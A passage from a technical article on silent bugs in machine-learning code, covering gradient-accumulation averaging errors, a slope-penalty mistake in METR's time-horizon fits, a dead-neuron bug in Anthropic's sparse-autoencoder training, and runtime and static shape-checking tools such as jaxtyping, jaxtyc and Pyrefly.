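| Weight per prediction, mean of means | 1/20 | 1/200 | (3 + 2)/2 = 2.50 |

Each token in the short text carries ten times as much weight in the gradient as a token in the long one. If both texts had the same average loss, the two combined losses would be equal, but their gradients would usually still differ.

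The size of the gap follows from a short formula:

overall mean − mean of means = covariance of token count and mean loss ÷ average token count

In the example this is −22.5/55, or −0.41. The error can also go in the other direction. If the short text had a loss of 2 and the long text a loss of 3, the mean of means would still be 2.50, but the overall mean would be 2.91.

The same mistake can occur in evaluation code. Suppose a program runs 100 questions in batches of 32, 32, 32 and 4, then averages the four batch accuracies. Each question in the last batch counts eight times as much as a question in a full batch. If a model answers 24 questions correctly in each full batch and none in the last, its accuracy is 72%, but the program reports 56%.

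### Discovery, size and repair

Hugging Face's maintainers agreed with Atry's description of the calculation but ruled out changing the loss in all their models because that would break existing code. One of them pointed out that automated tests already compared training with and without accumulation. The project's software later marked the report as stale.

The error became widely known in October 2024. *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), a post from the fine-tuning company Unsloth, credits Zhaofeng with discovering it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Adding up the gradients at higher precision made no difference, which counted against rounding error, a popular explanation. When Daniel and Michael then removed the denominator from the loss, the training curves for every way of splitting the batch coincided, which pointed to the denominator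 as the cause.

They also offer a proof that accumulation always gives a higher loss. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss whatever its length, so shorter texts have a higher loss per token. Without that assumption the claim is false, as the reversed example shows. In their training runs the loss was always higher with more accumulation, perhaps because the early tokens of a text have little context and are harder to predict.

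To measure the effect on the trained model, they fine-tuned a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, once on full batches of 16 and then with the same batches split in different ways. The distance between the resulting weights and the full-batch weights (the square root of the summed squared differences) grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of mini-batches increased. They attribute a distance of 0.0068 to rounding alone. They write that their fix cuts the error more than tenfold, but a drop from 0.0286 to 0.0068 would be about fourfold. The post gives no test scores for the adapters, so we can't tell whether the model behaved differently.

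Other reports suggest that the damage depends on the size of the mini-batches. A user who compared 32 mini-batches of one text each with a single batch of 32 found the split version much worse. muellerzr (2024), who wrote the fix for Transformers, compared four mini-batches of 8 with a batch of 32 and concluded that full fine-tuning did not seem to be affected. Mini-batches of eight texts have more similar token counts than single texts do, so the error should be smaller. In *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user training an image captioner got a first loss of 4.0953 with four mini-batches of 16 and 4.0978 with sixteen of 4, a difference of 0.06%.

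The repair, which Hugging Face merged on October 17, 2024, loads all the mini-batches for an update in advance and counts their prediction targets. The loss function can then sum the losses and divide by that count. A reviewer asked whether the count could always skip the first token of each text, and another answered that this works for models that predict the next token but not for other kinds. In the example above, failing to skip those tokens would mean dividing by 112 instead of 110. Unsloth's Daniel Han also had to correct a denominator in the test written for the repair. Later, a user of version 4.46.1 asked in *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?* why the reported loss was far larger with accumulation, and found a line that multiplied the loss by the number of mini-batches.

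The old behavior can still occur with a custom loss function. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, the function has to accept the token count as an argument. Otherwise the library divides the loss by the number of mini-batches, so a function that returns a mean over tokens will produce a mean of means.

### Tests that depend on the right data

Shape checks find no error in the accumulation code, because each mini-batch gives a scalar loss, and dividing the sum of these losses by a whole number gives a scalar even if the divisor is wrong. Symbolic dimensions don't help much either, because the correct divisor usually depends on how many positions are padding, which is determined by the label tensor's values, not its shape.

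Comparing the result with a directly computed mean can expose either error, but only on suitable data. Hugging Face's *Accelerate documentation* trains a one-weight model on the numbers 1 to 8, once in four pairs and once all together, and gets a final weight of 2.04000 both ways. This comparison hides the problem because the pairs are equal in size. Their means are 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5, which average to the correct 4.5. Splitting the same numbers into 1–6 and 7–8 gives means of 3.5 and 7.5, which average to 5.5. The tests that the maintainer cited to Atry presumably had the same weakness.

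The running-mean bug goes undetected under different conditions. With one prompt per batch, the batch number equals the number of samples, so the code is correct. A single batch of two prompts is enough to expose the bug. If a feature has the values 0 and 10 on those prompts, the code returns 10 instead of 5, or 0 if the prompts are swapped.

| Test | Catches the running-mean bug | Catches the mean of means |
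|---|---|---|
| Same value for every sample and token | No | No |
| One sample per batch, unequal lengths, compared with the direct mean | No | Yes |
| Several samples per batch, equal lengths, compared with the direct mean | Yes | No |
| Samples in reverse order, with equal-sized batches | Yes | No |
| Same samples split into different batches, with unequal lengths and values | Yes | Yes |

The last test checks an invariant, a property that should hold for any input. Programs divide data into batches to fit it in memory, so the division should not change an average beyond a small rounding error. For training code, the test should compare gradients as well as losses. One reviewer of the Transformers repair suggested such a test for the size of the gradients.

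This invariant allows weightings other than equal weight for every token. Fireworks AI, which runs a training service, lets users divide by the number of tokens or by the number of texts, and recommends the latter for some methods that learn from preferences between answers. If the loss first averages over the tokens within each text, dividing by the number of texts weights every text equally however the program forms its batches, so it passes the test. A mean over mini-batches of several texts generally fails, because a text's weight then depends on which other texts share its mini-batch.

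## Mistakes in METR's time horizons and Anthropic's autoencoder training

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of AI progress called the time horizon. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. Until March 2026, the code that fitted this curve contained a mistake.

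METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

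### The fitted curve

The version of the test that METR used in March 2026 has about 230 tasks, which each model typically attempts eight times. In a research note, METR gives the probability of success on a task of length t as a logistic function of log t, which is the same as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

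horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At p = 0.8 it equals 1/4, so with h = 4 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 1 hour. With β = 0.5, h is multiplied by 1/16 and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over 1 hour, which implies a β of about 0.6.

METR fits h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. If a share S of attempts at a task succeed, the task adds S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p) to the sum that the program maximizes. METR groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones.

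### A penalty on the slope

Until March 3, 2026, the code maximized something else:

C × (weighted sum over tasks) − β², with C = 10

Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to keep noisy estimates from becoming extreme. This one pulls β toward zero, the value at which task length would make no difference to success.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at a 15-minute task and 50% of its attempts at a 4-hour task, and both tasks have weight 1. The two fits are:

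| | Maximum likelihood | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success, 15-minute task | 80% | 77% |
| Predicted success, 4-hour task | 50% | 53% |
| β | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |

The penalty flattens the curve but doesn't restrict shifting it left or right, so the average predicted success stays at the observed 65%. The curve therefore pivots around a point between the two tasks. This model's 50% point is to the right of the pivot, so flattening the curve moves it further right. A weaker model that scores 50% on the short task and 20% on the long one has its 50% point to the left of the pivot, and its horizon falls from 15 minutes to about 11. The 80% horizon falls for both models, by about 35% for the stronger one and 63% for the weaker one.

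The size of these shifts depends on the weights, but METR reports shifts in the same directions in its real data. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models, tended to lower those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons.

### The size of the correction

According to METR, fixing the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It affected earlier models' 50% horizons less but their 80% horizons more. For Claude Opus 4.6, the news site Aigazine had reported an estimate of about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. Two days after the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally even after the correction.

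A horizon that falls by 20% when corrected was 25% too high. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days counting only from 2024. At those rates, a 25% overestimate equals about four to six weeks of progress. The mistake also made growth look slightly faster than it was, because it raised the horizons estimated for strong models and lowered those for weak ones.

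Some reasonable choices matter more than this mistake. METR thought pulling slopes toward zero "was not well motivated", but that pulling them toward the average slope of all models could make sense. When METR tried the second approach, predictions on held-out tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger, up to the limit where all models share one slope. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found that a shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. A shared slope would put Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over 8 hours.

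METR has not explained how it found the mistake, either in its research note, in the one-line entry in its change log, or in its *Progress Report* (2026), which lists the correction among METR's publications. To fix the mistake, METR kept the penalty in the code but raised C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

### Recovering known parameters

A shape checker would not have found the penalty, because it changes the result's value but not its shape. With T tasks, the weights, success rates and predicted probabilities all have shape (T,). The weighted sum and β² are both scalars, and subtracting one scalar from another is always legal.

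A parameter-recovery test would have caught this mistake. The programmer picks values for h and β, generates results from the curve, and checks that the fitting code returns the same values. The example above can serve as such a test, because success rates of 80% and 50% lie exactly on the curve with h = 4 hours and β = 0.5. The penalized fit instead returns 5 hours 20 minutes and 0.40, so it fails the test. Exact success rates also avoid the noise of simulated passes and failures, which could hide a small bias unless the test repeats the simulation many times.

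As with the averaging errors, a test needs suitable data to reveal the problem. If the model scores 80% on the 15-minute task and 20% on the 4-hour task, the true values are h = 1 hour and β = 1. The penalty reduces β to 0.77 but leaves h at 1 hour, because the 50% point is now at the pivot. A test that checked only the 50% horizon would therefore pass. Too much data can also hide the problem, since a penalty that distorts a fit to a few tasks may barely affect a fit to thousands.

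Recovery tests check the code against the assumed curve, but the curve itself may be wrong. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was strictly better. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve and raise the 50% horizon. A programmer might reasonably write a test requiring that better results never lower the horizon, and the corrected code would fail it.

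In January, before the correction, METR (2026) noted a related problem. Doing better on tasks near a model's 20% horizon can lower its 80% horizon, because the curve has only two parameters, too few to fit its top and bottom separately. One of METR's reasons for not switching to a more flexible curve was that it runs about 300,000 logistic fits.

Nguyen and Fithian fit a more flexible curve and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This pattern would not appear in data simulated from METR's own formula.

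These choices matter most for models near the upper end of the task suite, where few long tasks constrain the curve. In May 2026 METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update adds tasks that would take people far longer.

### Errors in scores and task lengths

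METR has also documented mistakes in the data used in the fit. When it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 old tasks and changed 53. METR says these tasks generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had errors in their scoring functions, but it doesn't say how many had each problem.

GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes with the new suite, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also added 73 tasks and attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and random noise, so the scoring errors don't explain all of the difference.

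A broken scoring function still returns a pass or a fail for each attempt, so the table of results keeps its shape and a shape check would miss the error. The obvious test is to run the function on a known correct solution and a known incorrect one. A shape check could catch code that averaged over the wrong axis, because the axes for models (14), tasks (228) and attempts (about eight) have different lengths. METR has not reported a mistake of that kind.

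Each task's human length is also an average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if two people finish a task in 1 hour and 4 hours, its length is 2 hours. A third person who gives up after 8 hours doesn't count. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%, more than the regularization mistake did. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR openly chose to leave out the failures, and there is one length per task either way, so the array of lengths has the same shape.

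### Neurons marked dead at the start

Anthropic found its mistake in code for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Because SAEs set negative values to zero, a feature whose input is negative for every token never becomes active, and the ordinary loss gives no gradient that could revive it. Researchers call such a feature a dead neuron.

The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, proposed a remedy called ghost grads. This method runs the dead neurons separately with an exponential function, which always gives a positive output. It then adds a loss for the difference between their scaled-down output and the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The gradient of this loss pushes the dead neurons toward reconstructing that missing part.

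In these experiments, a neuron counted as dead if it had not been active for 2 million tokens, so no neuron could be dead when training began. In February, Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every neuron as dead for the first steps of training, so the extra loss applied to all of them. The method scales this loss to the same size as the ordinary reconstruction loss, so the effect was unlikely to be small.

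Fixing the bug increased the training loss, even excluding the ghost-grads term, so anyone judging the code by its loss would have preferred the faulty version.

The bug makes the January results harder to interpret. Anthropic had reported that ghost grads left very few dead neurons, often none, and that the SAEs did at least as well as those trained with its previous method at the same number of live neurons. If those runs contained the bug, which seems likely, they tested ghost grads together with an unplanned treatment of all neurons at the start of training. Anthropic did not publish a bug-free repeat of the comparison. In February the team still considered ghost grads a big improvement for one-layer language models, but it had seen little difference in its first experiments on larger models and wrote that it didn't have a great understanding of when or why the method helped.

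In March, Anthropic reported that after other changes to its training, including bug fixes, several earlier techniques no longer brought meaningful improvements. It added notes to the January and February posts saying that its views on ghost grads had changed and pointing to this update. That removed the main reason to use ghost grads, which roughly doubled the computation needed to train an SAE. Anthropic did not single out the bug among the changes, so we can't tell how much of the original benefit came from the bug.

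### Asserting the share of dead neurons

For an SAE with F features, a program can record which neurons are dead in a tensor of F true-or-false values, which has shape (F,) whatever the values are. If the program instead copies the dead neurons into a separate tensor, the size of one axis is the number of dead neurons. At the start, that size would be F when it should be 0, but a shape annotation would still have to accept any size because the number of dead neurons changes during training.

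An assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false, could have caught the bug at the first step. It would check that the share of dead neurons is zero until the SAE has processed 2 million tokens, which covers the first 61 steps with batches of 32,768 tokens.

Two similar checks could miss the bug. A programmer might test the rule on three neurons that were last active 0, 1.5 million and 3 million tokens ago, and confirm that only the third counts as dead. This test would pass if the fault lay in the starting values, which fits the symptoms, although Anthropic has not published the cause. Checking the share of dead neurons at the end of training would also miss the bug, since it affected only the beginning.

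Anthropic's later *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another quantity that a program could check at the first step, the fraction of the data on which each feature is active. The team sets the encoder's starting constants so that this fraction is 10,000/m, where m is the number of features. With a million features, it is 1%. The post originally gave the wrong range for the initial decoder weights, −1/n to 1/n instead of −1/√n to 1/√n, where n is the length of the activation vector. With n = 4,096, the printed range is 64 times too narrow. A weight matrix created from the original text would still have had the right shape, and a test based on the same text would have passed.

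## jaxtyping: shape annotations checked while the program runs

Most of the errors documented so far left every shape correct, so no shape checker would have caught them. Jaxtyping, Patrick Kidger's Python library, is one of the simplest tools for catching mistakes that do change a shape. It checks tensors against the shapes written in a function's definition while the function runs.

Kidger's first attempt was torchtyping, which used annotations like TensorType["batch", "x_channels"], an example from the forum thread *Typing in Pytorch*. Its repository dates from March 2021 and last changed in August 2024, according to ecosyste.ms' *torchtyping*. The description of torchtyping now recommends jaxtyping for new projects, partly because torchtyping doesn't work with static type checkers. Despite its name, jaxtyping supports PyTorch, NumPy, TensorFlow and MLX as well as JAX, Google's array library,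 according to its *Getting started* page. Its package page, *jaxtyping* (Kidger, 2026), still gives its development status as alpha.

### One annotated function

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is processing a true statement. This function computes a probe's score for each prompt:

```python
from beartype import beartype
from jaxtyping import Float, jaxtyped
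from torch import Tensor

@jaxtyped(typechecker=beartype)
def probe_scores(
    acts: Float[Tensor, "prompt feature"],
    direction: Float[Tensor, "feature"],
) -> Float[Tensor, "prompt"]:
    return acts @ direction
```

The first annotation means a PyTorch tensor of floating-point numbers with two axes. Suppose a program calls the function with activations of shape (32, 64) and a direction of shape (64,):

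1. jaxtyping starts an empty record of axis names for this call.
2. The checker compares the activations with their annotation. Neither name has a size yet, so "prompt" becomes 32 and "feature" becomes 64.
3. The checker compares the direction with its annotation. "feature" is already 64, and the sizes match.
4. The function's body runs and returns a tensor of shape (32,).
5. The checker goes through the arguments again, together with the result, and finds that "prompt" is still 32.

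A direction of shape (128,) would stop the program at step 3, before the multiplication, with a message that gives the argument and the sizes recorded so far. A direction of shape (64, 1) would also fail there, because it has two axes.

jaxtyping defines what counts as a match but leaves it to a separate library to request the comparison. The usual choices are beartype, as here, and typeguard. For a single tensor they do the same job, but they can differ for a list of tensors. jaxtyping's introduction describes beartype as checking random pieces of an argument and typeguard as checking everything. Typeguard's *User guide*, however, shows checking all items of a collection as an option the programmer sets, so a list with one bad tensor might pass either library.

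jaxtyping's record of names and sizes lasts for one function call. According to its source code, if one checked function calls another, the inner one starts a new record, and jaxtyping doesn't compare the two. Using a name only once in a function therefore checks very little. If one function returns a "layer head" table of shape (24, 16) and the next declares its only argument as "head layer", the second accepts the table and sets "head" to 24 and "layer" to 16.

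### Looser and stricter annotations

The shape string can contain more than names:

| Written in the string | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| `12` | An axis of size 12 |
| `heads=12` | The same, with the name as a comment |
| `#feature` | An axis with the size of "feature", or of size 1 |
| `_` or `_feature` | One axis of any size, unchecked |
| `*batch` | Zero or more axes, whose sizes must match wherever `*batch` appears |
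| `...` | Zero or more axes of any size, unchecked |
| `token-1` | An axis one shorter than "token" |
| (an empty string) | A scalar |

The `#` marker allows broadcasting along an axis where it is intended. Kauldron is a library that builds on jaxtyping and typeguard. Its documentation page *Type Annotations and Shape checking* gives an example that declares an image as `*b h w c` and its mask as `*b h w #c`. For images of shape (8, 64, 64, 3), a mask of shape (8, 64, 64, 1) passes because its last axis may have size 1. A mask of shape (8, 32, 32, 1) raises an error.

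Expressions like `token-1` are useful in code that scores a model's predictions, because there is no prediction for the first token. jaxtyping can evaluate such an expression only after `token` has been given a size, so programmers mostly use them for return values. A shape string can also take a size from an ordinary argument. For example, a function with arguments `n_layers` and `n_heads` can declare its result as `"{n_layers} {n_heads}"`. jaxtyping would then reject a (16, 24) table if the model has 24 layers and 16 heads, even if no other tensor in the function has those axes.

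### The five classes of error

Incompatible sizes crash the program with or without jaxtyping. The annotations move the crash to the start of the function and add the axis names to the error message, which mainly saves debugging time.

Unintended broadcasting is where the library helps most. Suppose a researcher measures a probe's accuracy like this:

```python
@jaxtyped(typechecker=beartype)
def accuracy(
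    scores: Float[Tensor, "prompt"],
    labels: Bool[Tensor, "prompt"],
) -> Float[Tensor, ""]:
    return ((scores > 0) == labels).float().mean()
```

PyTorch's standard linear layer with one output gives scores of shape (32, 1), not (32,). Without annotations, comparing these scores with 32 labels produces a 32 by 32 table of every prediction against every label. If half the labels are true and the probe is perfect, half of the pairs agree, so the program reports 50% accuracy and the researcher would conclude that the probe had found nothing. With 90% true labels, the same probe would score 82%. The annotated function rejects the scores because they have two axes. Declaring both arguments as `*batch` would also catch the mismatch, but `...` would not.

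The protection disappears if the broadcast happens inside a function:

```python
@jaxtyped(typechecker=beartype)
def probe_accuracy(
    acts: Float[Tensor, "prompt feature"],
    weights: Float[Tensor, "feature 1"],
    labels: Bool[Tensor, "prompt"],
) -> Float[Tensor, ""]:
    scores = acts @ weights
    return ((scores > 0) == labels).float().mean()
```

The inputs and the scalar result match their annotations, so the function returns 50% without an error. The library's source code shows that it builds two dummy functions with the same arguments as the real one but no real body, and gives only these to beartype or typeguard. One checks the arguments before the call and the other checks the arguments and the result afterward, so the real body runs unchecked.

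A programmer can add a check by hand after the multiplication:

```python
assert isinstance(scores, Float[Tensor, "prompt"])
```

This check uses the same record of names as the arguments, so it would stop the program on a mismatch. Import hooks, which change code as Python loads it, can reduce the manual work, and beartype's hooks also check annotated variable assignments. An older tool, tsanley, made such checks its main feature. Its announcement, *Tsanley*, shows a function that labels its intermediate results with shapes. The tool flags a mean over the batch axis because the label calls for a mean over time.

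Swapped axes get through if their sizes are equal. Here is a function that should leave the order of a table alone:

```python
@jaxtyped(typechecker=beartype)
def normalize(
    effects: Float[Tensor, "layer head"],
) -> Float[Tensor, "layer head"]:
    return (effects / effects.abs().max()).T
```

The `.T` at the end transposes the table by mistake. For GPT-2 small, "layer" and "head" are both 12, so the check passes. The check fails on a model with 24 layers and 16 heads, so one easy precaution is to test such code on made-up data where every axis has a different size.

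A reduction over the wrong axis needs different sizes too, and it also needs an annotation on the result of the reduction. In the earlier example of three problems with two attempts each, the evaluator should take the maximum over attempts first. As a separate function, that step looks like this:

```python
@jaxtyped(typechecker=beartype)
def solved_at_least_once(
    results: Float[Tensor, "problem attempt"],
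) -> Float[Tensor, "problem"]:
    return results.amax(dim=0)
```

The code takes the maximum over axis 0, the problems, and returns two numbers instead of three, so the check fails. The check would pass if there were three attempts per problem, or if the function went on to average the maxima and return a scalar.

Annotations can't detect a wrong value with the right shape. The code in Lambert's *Lecture 4*, part of a course on training language models with human feedback, scores a model's predictions after dropping the last position from the predictions and the first token from the text. If a programmer instead dropped the first position from the predictions and the last token from the text, the code would compare each prediction with the wrong token, but both tensors would still have length `token-1`.

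Lambert says shape mismatches are one of the silent mistakes that make this kind of training hard to debug. He also lists five common silent bugs, including training on padding and putting a reward at the wrong position. Shape annotations wouldn't catch any of these five bugs as he describes them.

### Broadcasting bugs in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards for what it does. The code often combines a network's output, which tends to have shape (n, 1), with a list of n rewards. OpenAI's *Solution to Exercise 2.2*, from a course for beginners, uses a deliberate bug of this kind. The algorithm trains a network to estimate the total future reward of an action. For each action i in a batch, the target is

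rᵢ + γ(1 − dᵢ)q′ᵢ

where r is the immediate reward, d is 1 if the episode ended and 0 otherwise, q′ is the estimate for the next step, and γ is a discount factor. If the estimates have shape (n, 1) and the rewards (n,), the program instead compares the estimate for action i with rⱼ + γ(1 − dⱼ)q′ᵢ for every j in the batch. The estimate that minimizes this loss is

average reward + γ × (share of actions that did not end an episode) × q′ᵢ

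The action's own reward counts no more than any other reward in the batch. If two actions earn 0 and 10 and both end their episodes, the network should learn 0 and 10 but learns 5 for both. OpenAI reports that training fails in almost every environment but makes some progress on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, because quirks of that environment partly cancel the errors. Someone who tested only on HalfCheetah might blame the algorithm for the poor results. Declaring the network's output as `Float[Tensor, "batch"]` would stop the program on the first call.

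The same mistake would be worse in Lambert's basic code for language models. The code centers the rewards by subtracting their average, multiplies each centered reward by the log-probability of the matching answer, and uses the negative average of the products as the loss. It gives the shape of both inputs as (B,), but only in comments. If two answers have rewards 1 and 0 and log-probabilities −10 and −20, the correct loss is −2.5. But if the rewards arrive with shape (2, 1), the program multiplies each centered reward by both log-probabilities and averages the four products (−5, −10, 5 and 10), which gives 0. The loss is 0 for any rewards, because centered rewards always add up to 0. The gradient is also 0, so the model learns nothing from this loss.

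Such bugs also turn up outside exercises. In the forum thread *Weird bug*, a user was training a network to predict returns (total future rewards), with returns of shape (n,) and predictions of shape (n, 1). The model converged with one version of the loss but not with another that should have been identical. The user suspected PyTorch's gradients, but later found that they had accidentally changed the shape of a variable that later functions relied on. They did not post those functions, so the operation that went wrong is unknown, though a shape mismatch that doesn't crash usually involves broadcasting. Annotations on the later functions would probably have flagged the variable on the first call.

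A bug in a public repository is easier to reconstruct. rank-Yu (2026), in *[algo] fix gspo sequence ratio broadcast*, corrected training code for language models that computes one number per text and multiplies it by a mask over tokens. The numbers had shape (B,) and the mask (B, L), where B is the number of texts and L their length. Broadcasting compares B with L, so 8 texts of 100 tokens crash the program. A single text works correctly, which means that a quick trial could miss the bug. With 8 texts of 8 tokens, the code would run but apply the third text's number to the third token of every text. The repair turns (B,) into (B, 1), and an annotation can require that shape:

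```python
@jaxtyped(typechecker=beartype)
def spread_over_tokens(
    per_text: Float[Tensor, "text 1"],
    mask: Shaped[Tensor, "text token"],
) -> Float[Tensor, "text token"]:
    return per_text * mask
```

`Shaped` accepts any type of number. The function rejects a `per_text` tensor of shape (8,) however long the texts are, so it would catch the silent case and the single-text case as well as the crash.

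### Annotations that nothing checks

jaxtyping's *FAQ* warns that the library silently skips a dataclass field if its annotation is a string. Dataclasses are Python classes that mainly store data, so they would be a natural place to keep a set of activations with their labels. The line `from __future__ import annotations` turns every annotation below it into a string, so it can disable these checks for a whole file. Even when the checks work, they run only when the program creates the object, so they won't catch a field that gets a tensor of the wrong shape later.

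For functions, jaxtyping tries to turn the strings back into annotations. If it can't find one of the names, it accepts any value wherever that function has a string annotation. A likely cause is that the programmer imported the name in a block that is only for static type checkers and that Python skips when the program runs.

The checks can also be off for ordinary reasons. Writing `@jaxtyped` without naming a checker produces a warning and leaves only the manual checks. Typeguard's decorator does nothing if Python runs in optimized mode. unxt's *Type Checking* describes a library that includes jaxtyping annotations but leaves the runtime checks off by default. A test that passes a tensor of the wrong shape and expects an error would reveal any of these problems.

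Common static type checkers for Python, such as mypy and pyright, treat `Float[Tensor, "prompt feature"]` as just `Tensor`. They can catch a string passed in place of a tensor, but not a tensor with the wrong axes. jaxtyping's developers argue that Python's static type system can't express operations such as broadcasting and stacking. However, the type checker Pyrefly now reads the same annotations and checks some shapes statically.

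### jaxtyc and prime-sized axes

In JAX, jaxtyping can also check shapes before a function is compiled. JAX first traces the function, which means running the Python code once with placeholders that have a shape and a number type but no values. The jaxtyping checks are part of the Python code, so they run during the trace. The compiled program contains only the array operations, so the checks don't slow down later calls. Skipping the checks on those calls loses little, because JAX traces the function again if the input shapes change. In ordinary PyTorch code, the checks run on every call.

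jaxtyc, a tool from 2026, uses tracing without any real inputs. It reads the jaxtyping annotations in a file, makes up a size for each axis name, and asks JAX what shape the function would return. Each name gets its own prime number, starting from 101. In a JAX version of the `normalize` function, "layer" might be 101 and "head" 103:

| Check | Declared shape | Returned shape | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
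| jaxtyping, GPT-2 small | (12, 12) | (12, 12) | Passes |
| jaxtyping, 24 layers and 16 heads | (24, 16) | (16, 24) | Error |
| jaxtyc | (101, 103) | (103, 101) | Error |

The check therefore catches the swap even if the researcher only uses GPT-2 small. It would also catch the maximum taken over the wrong axis in a test with three problems and three attempts.

Any distinct axis sizes would expose a swap, but primes also help if a program merges axes, because a product of two primes can come from only one pair of primes. Without primes, a merged size of 24 could come from 4 and 6 or from 3 and 8. Primes are less reliable when a program joins axes end to end, because different pairs can have the same sum. Sizes 101 and 109 add up to 210, and so do 103 and 107, so a checker that relied only on the sizes could confuse them.

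Made-up sizes can also cause false alarms. Transformer code often splits an axis of 768 features into 12 heads of 64. If the annotation calls that axis "feature", a made-up prime size won't divide evenly by 12, and the trace will fail on correct code. jaxtyc lets programmers suppress a warning with a comment, but they first have to work out that it is false.

jaxtyc's introductory example shows the wrong error message. The example function multiplies inputs with last axis "d_in" by a weight matrix of shape (d_in, d_out), and mistakenly transposes the matrix. The documentation shows an error saying that the result has the wrong last axis. But the transposed multiplication requires "d_in" and "d_out" to be equal, and jaxtyc gives them different primes, so the multiplication should fail in JAX before producing a result. jaxtyc would presumably still report the bug, as a failed trace. If the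 weight matrix were square at run time, neither JAX nor jaxtyping would detect the bug.

jaxtyc does not catch the probe that scores 50%. In a JAX version of `probe_accuracy`, the comparison produces a table of shape (101, 101), and the mean turns it into the expected scalar. A command that displays intermediate shapes would show the table to anyone who looked. JAX also has a stricter setting, which geeksilas, in *JaxTyping*, recommends against silent broadcasting. With `JAX_NUMPY_RANK_PROMOTION=raise`, JAX refuses to combine tensors with different numbers of axes, so the comparison of (101, 1) with (101,) fails. So does subtracting an average of shape (64,) from activations of shape (32, 64), unless the programmer first gives the average the shape (1, 64).

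Prime dimension sizes also fail to catch a reshape used in place of a transpose. Reshaping a table of shape (101, 103) to (103, 101) gives the same shape as transposing it, but puts the numbers in the wrong places.

For interpretability researchers, the biggest limit is that jaxtyc works only with JAX and two libraries built on it, Flax and Equinox, while TransformerLens and most of the code around it use PyTorch. shapels applies a similar idea to PyTorch. It works out tensor shapes in the programmer's editor and can display them even for tensors without annotations.

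## Pyrefly: shapes in a static type checker for Python

Most static type checkers ignore the shape in a jaxtyping annotation because Python's standard types have no good way to express it. A Python type can take other types as arguments, as in `list[int]`, but before Python 3.11 each class had to fix the number of arguments. A tensor type needs one argument per axis, and tensors can have any number of axes.

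PEP 646, adopted in Python 3.11, lets a generic class take a variable number of type arguments, so a single `Tensor` class can cover both `Tensor[Height, Width]` and `Tensor[Batch, Height, Width]`. Its main purpose was to help static checkers find shape mistakes in code that uses libraries such as NumPy and TensorFlow.

Before Python supported the idea, DeepMind tried it in tensor_annotations, an experimental library for TensorFlow and JAX with a separate class for each number of axes (`Tensor1`, `Tensor2` and so on). A co-author of the proposal describes the library in a PyTorch forum thread, *Feedback on PEP 646 (relevant to tensor typing)*. Programmers still choose an axis by its number, as in `sum(dim=3)`, but the type of the result lets a checker confirm that the sum removed the channel axis rather than, say, the width axis. The team preferred this to named axes because it required no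 changes to the array libraries' functions.

However, these labels don't support arithmetic. An attention layer joins the features of all its heads into one axis, and standard Python types can't express `Heads * Features`. Operators that change the number of axes are also a problem. In an April 2021 mailing-list post titled *PEP 646*, Curry, who wrote beartype, asked how anyone would write types for methods that return a tensor of a different shape. Matthew Rahtz, who co-wrote the PEP 646 proposal, replied that it was too soon to urge the big libraries to adopt the approach, and that tensor_annotations was a way to find out whether it worked.

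Standard Python still has no general answer to Curry's question. In a 2026 discussion, *Parameter specification and type variable tuple should support bounds*, someone who works on NumPy's types wrote that they can't generally describe functions that add or remove an axis, such as `expand_dims`, and have to list cases separately. PyTorch has thousands of operators, and many change shapes in more complicated ways than `expand_dims` does.

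### Sizes as expressions

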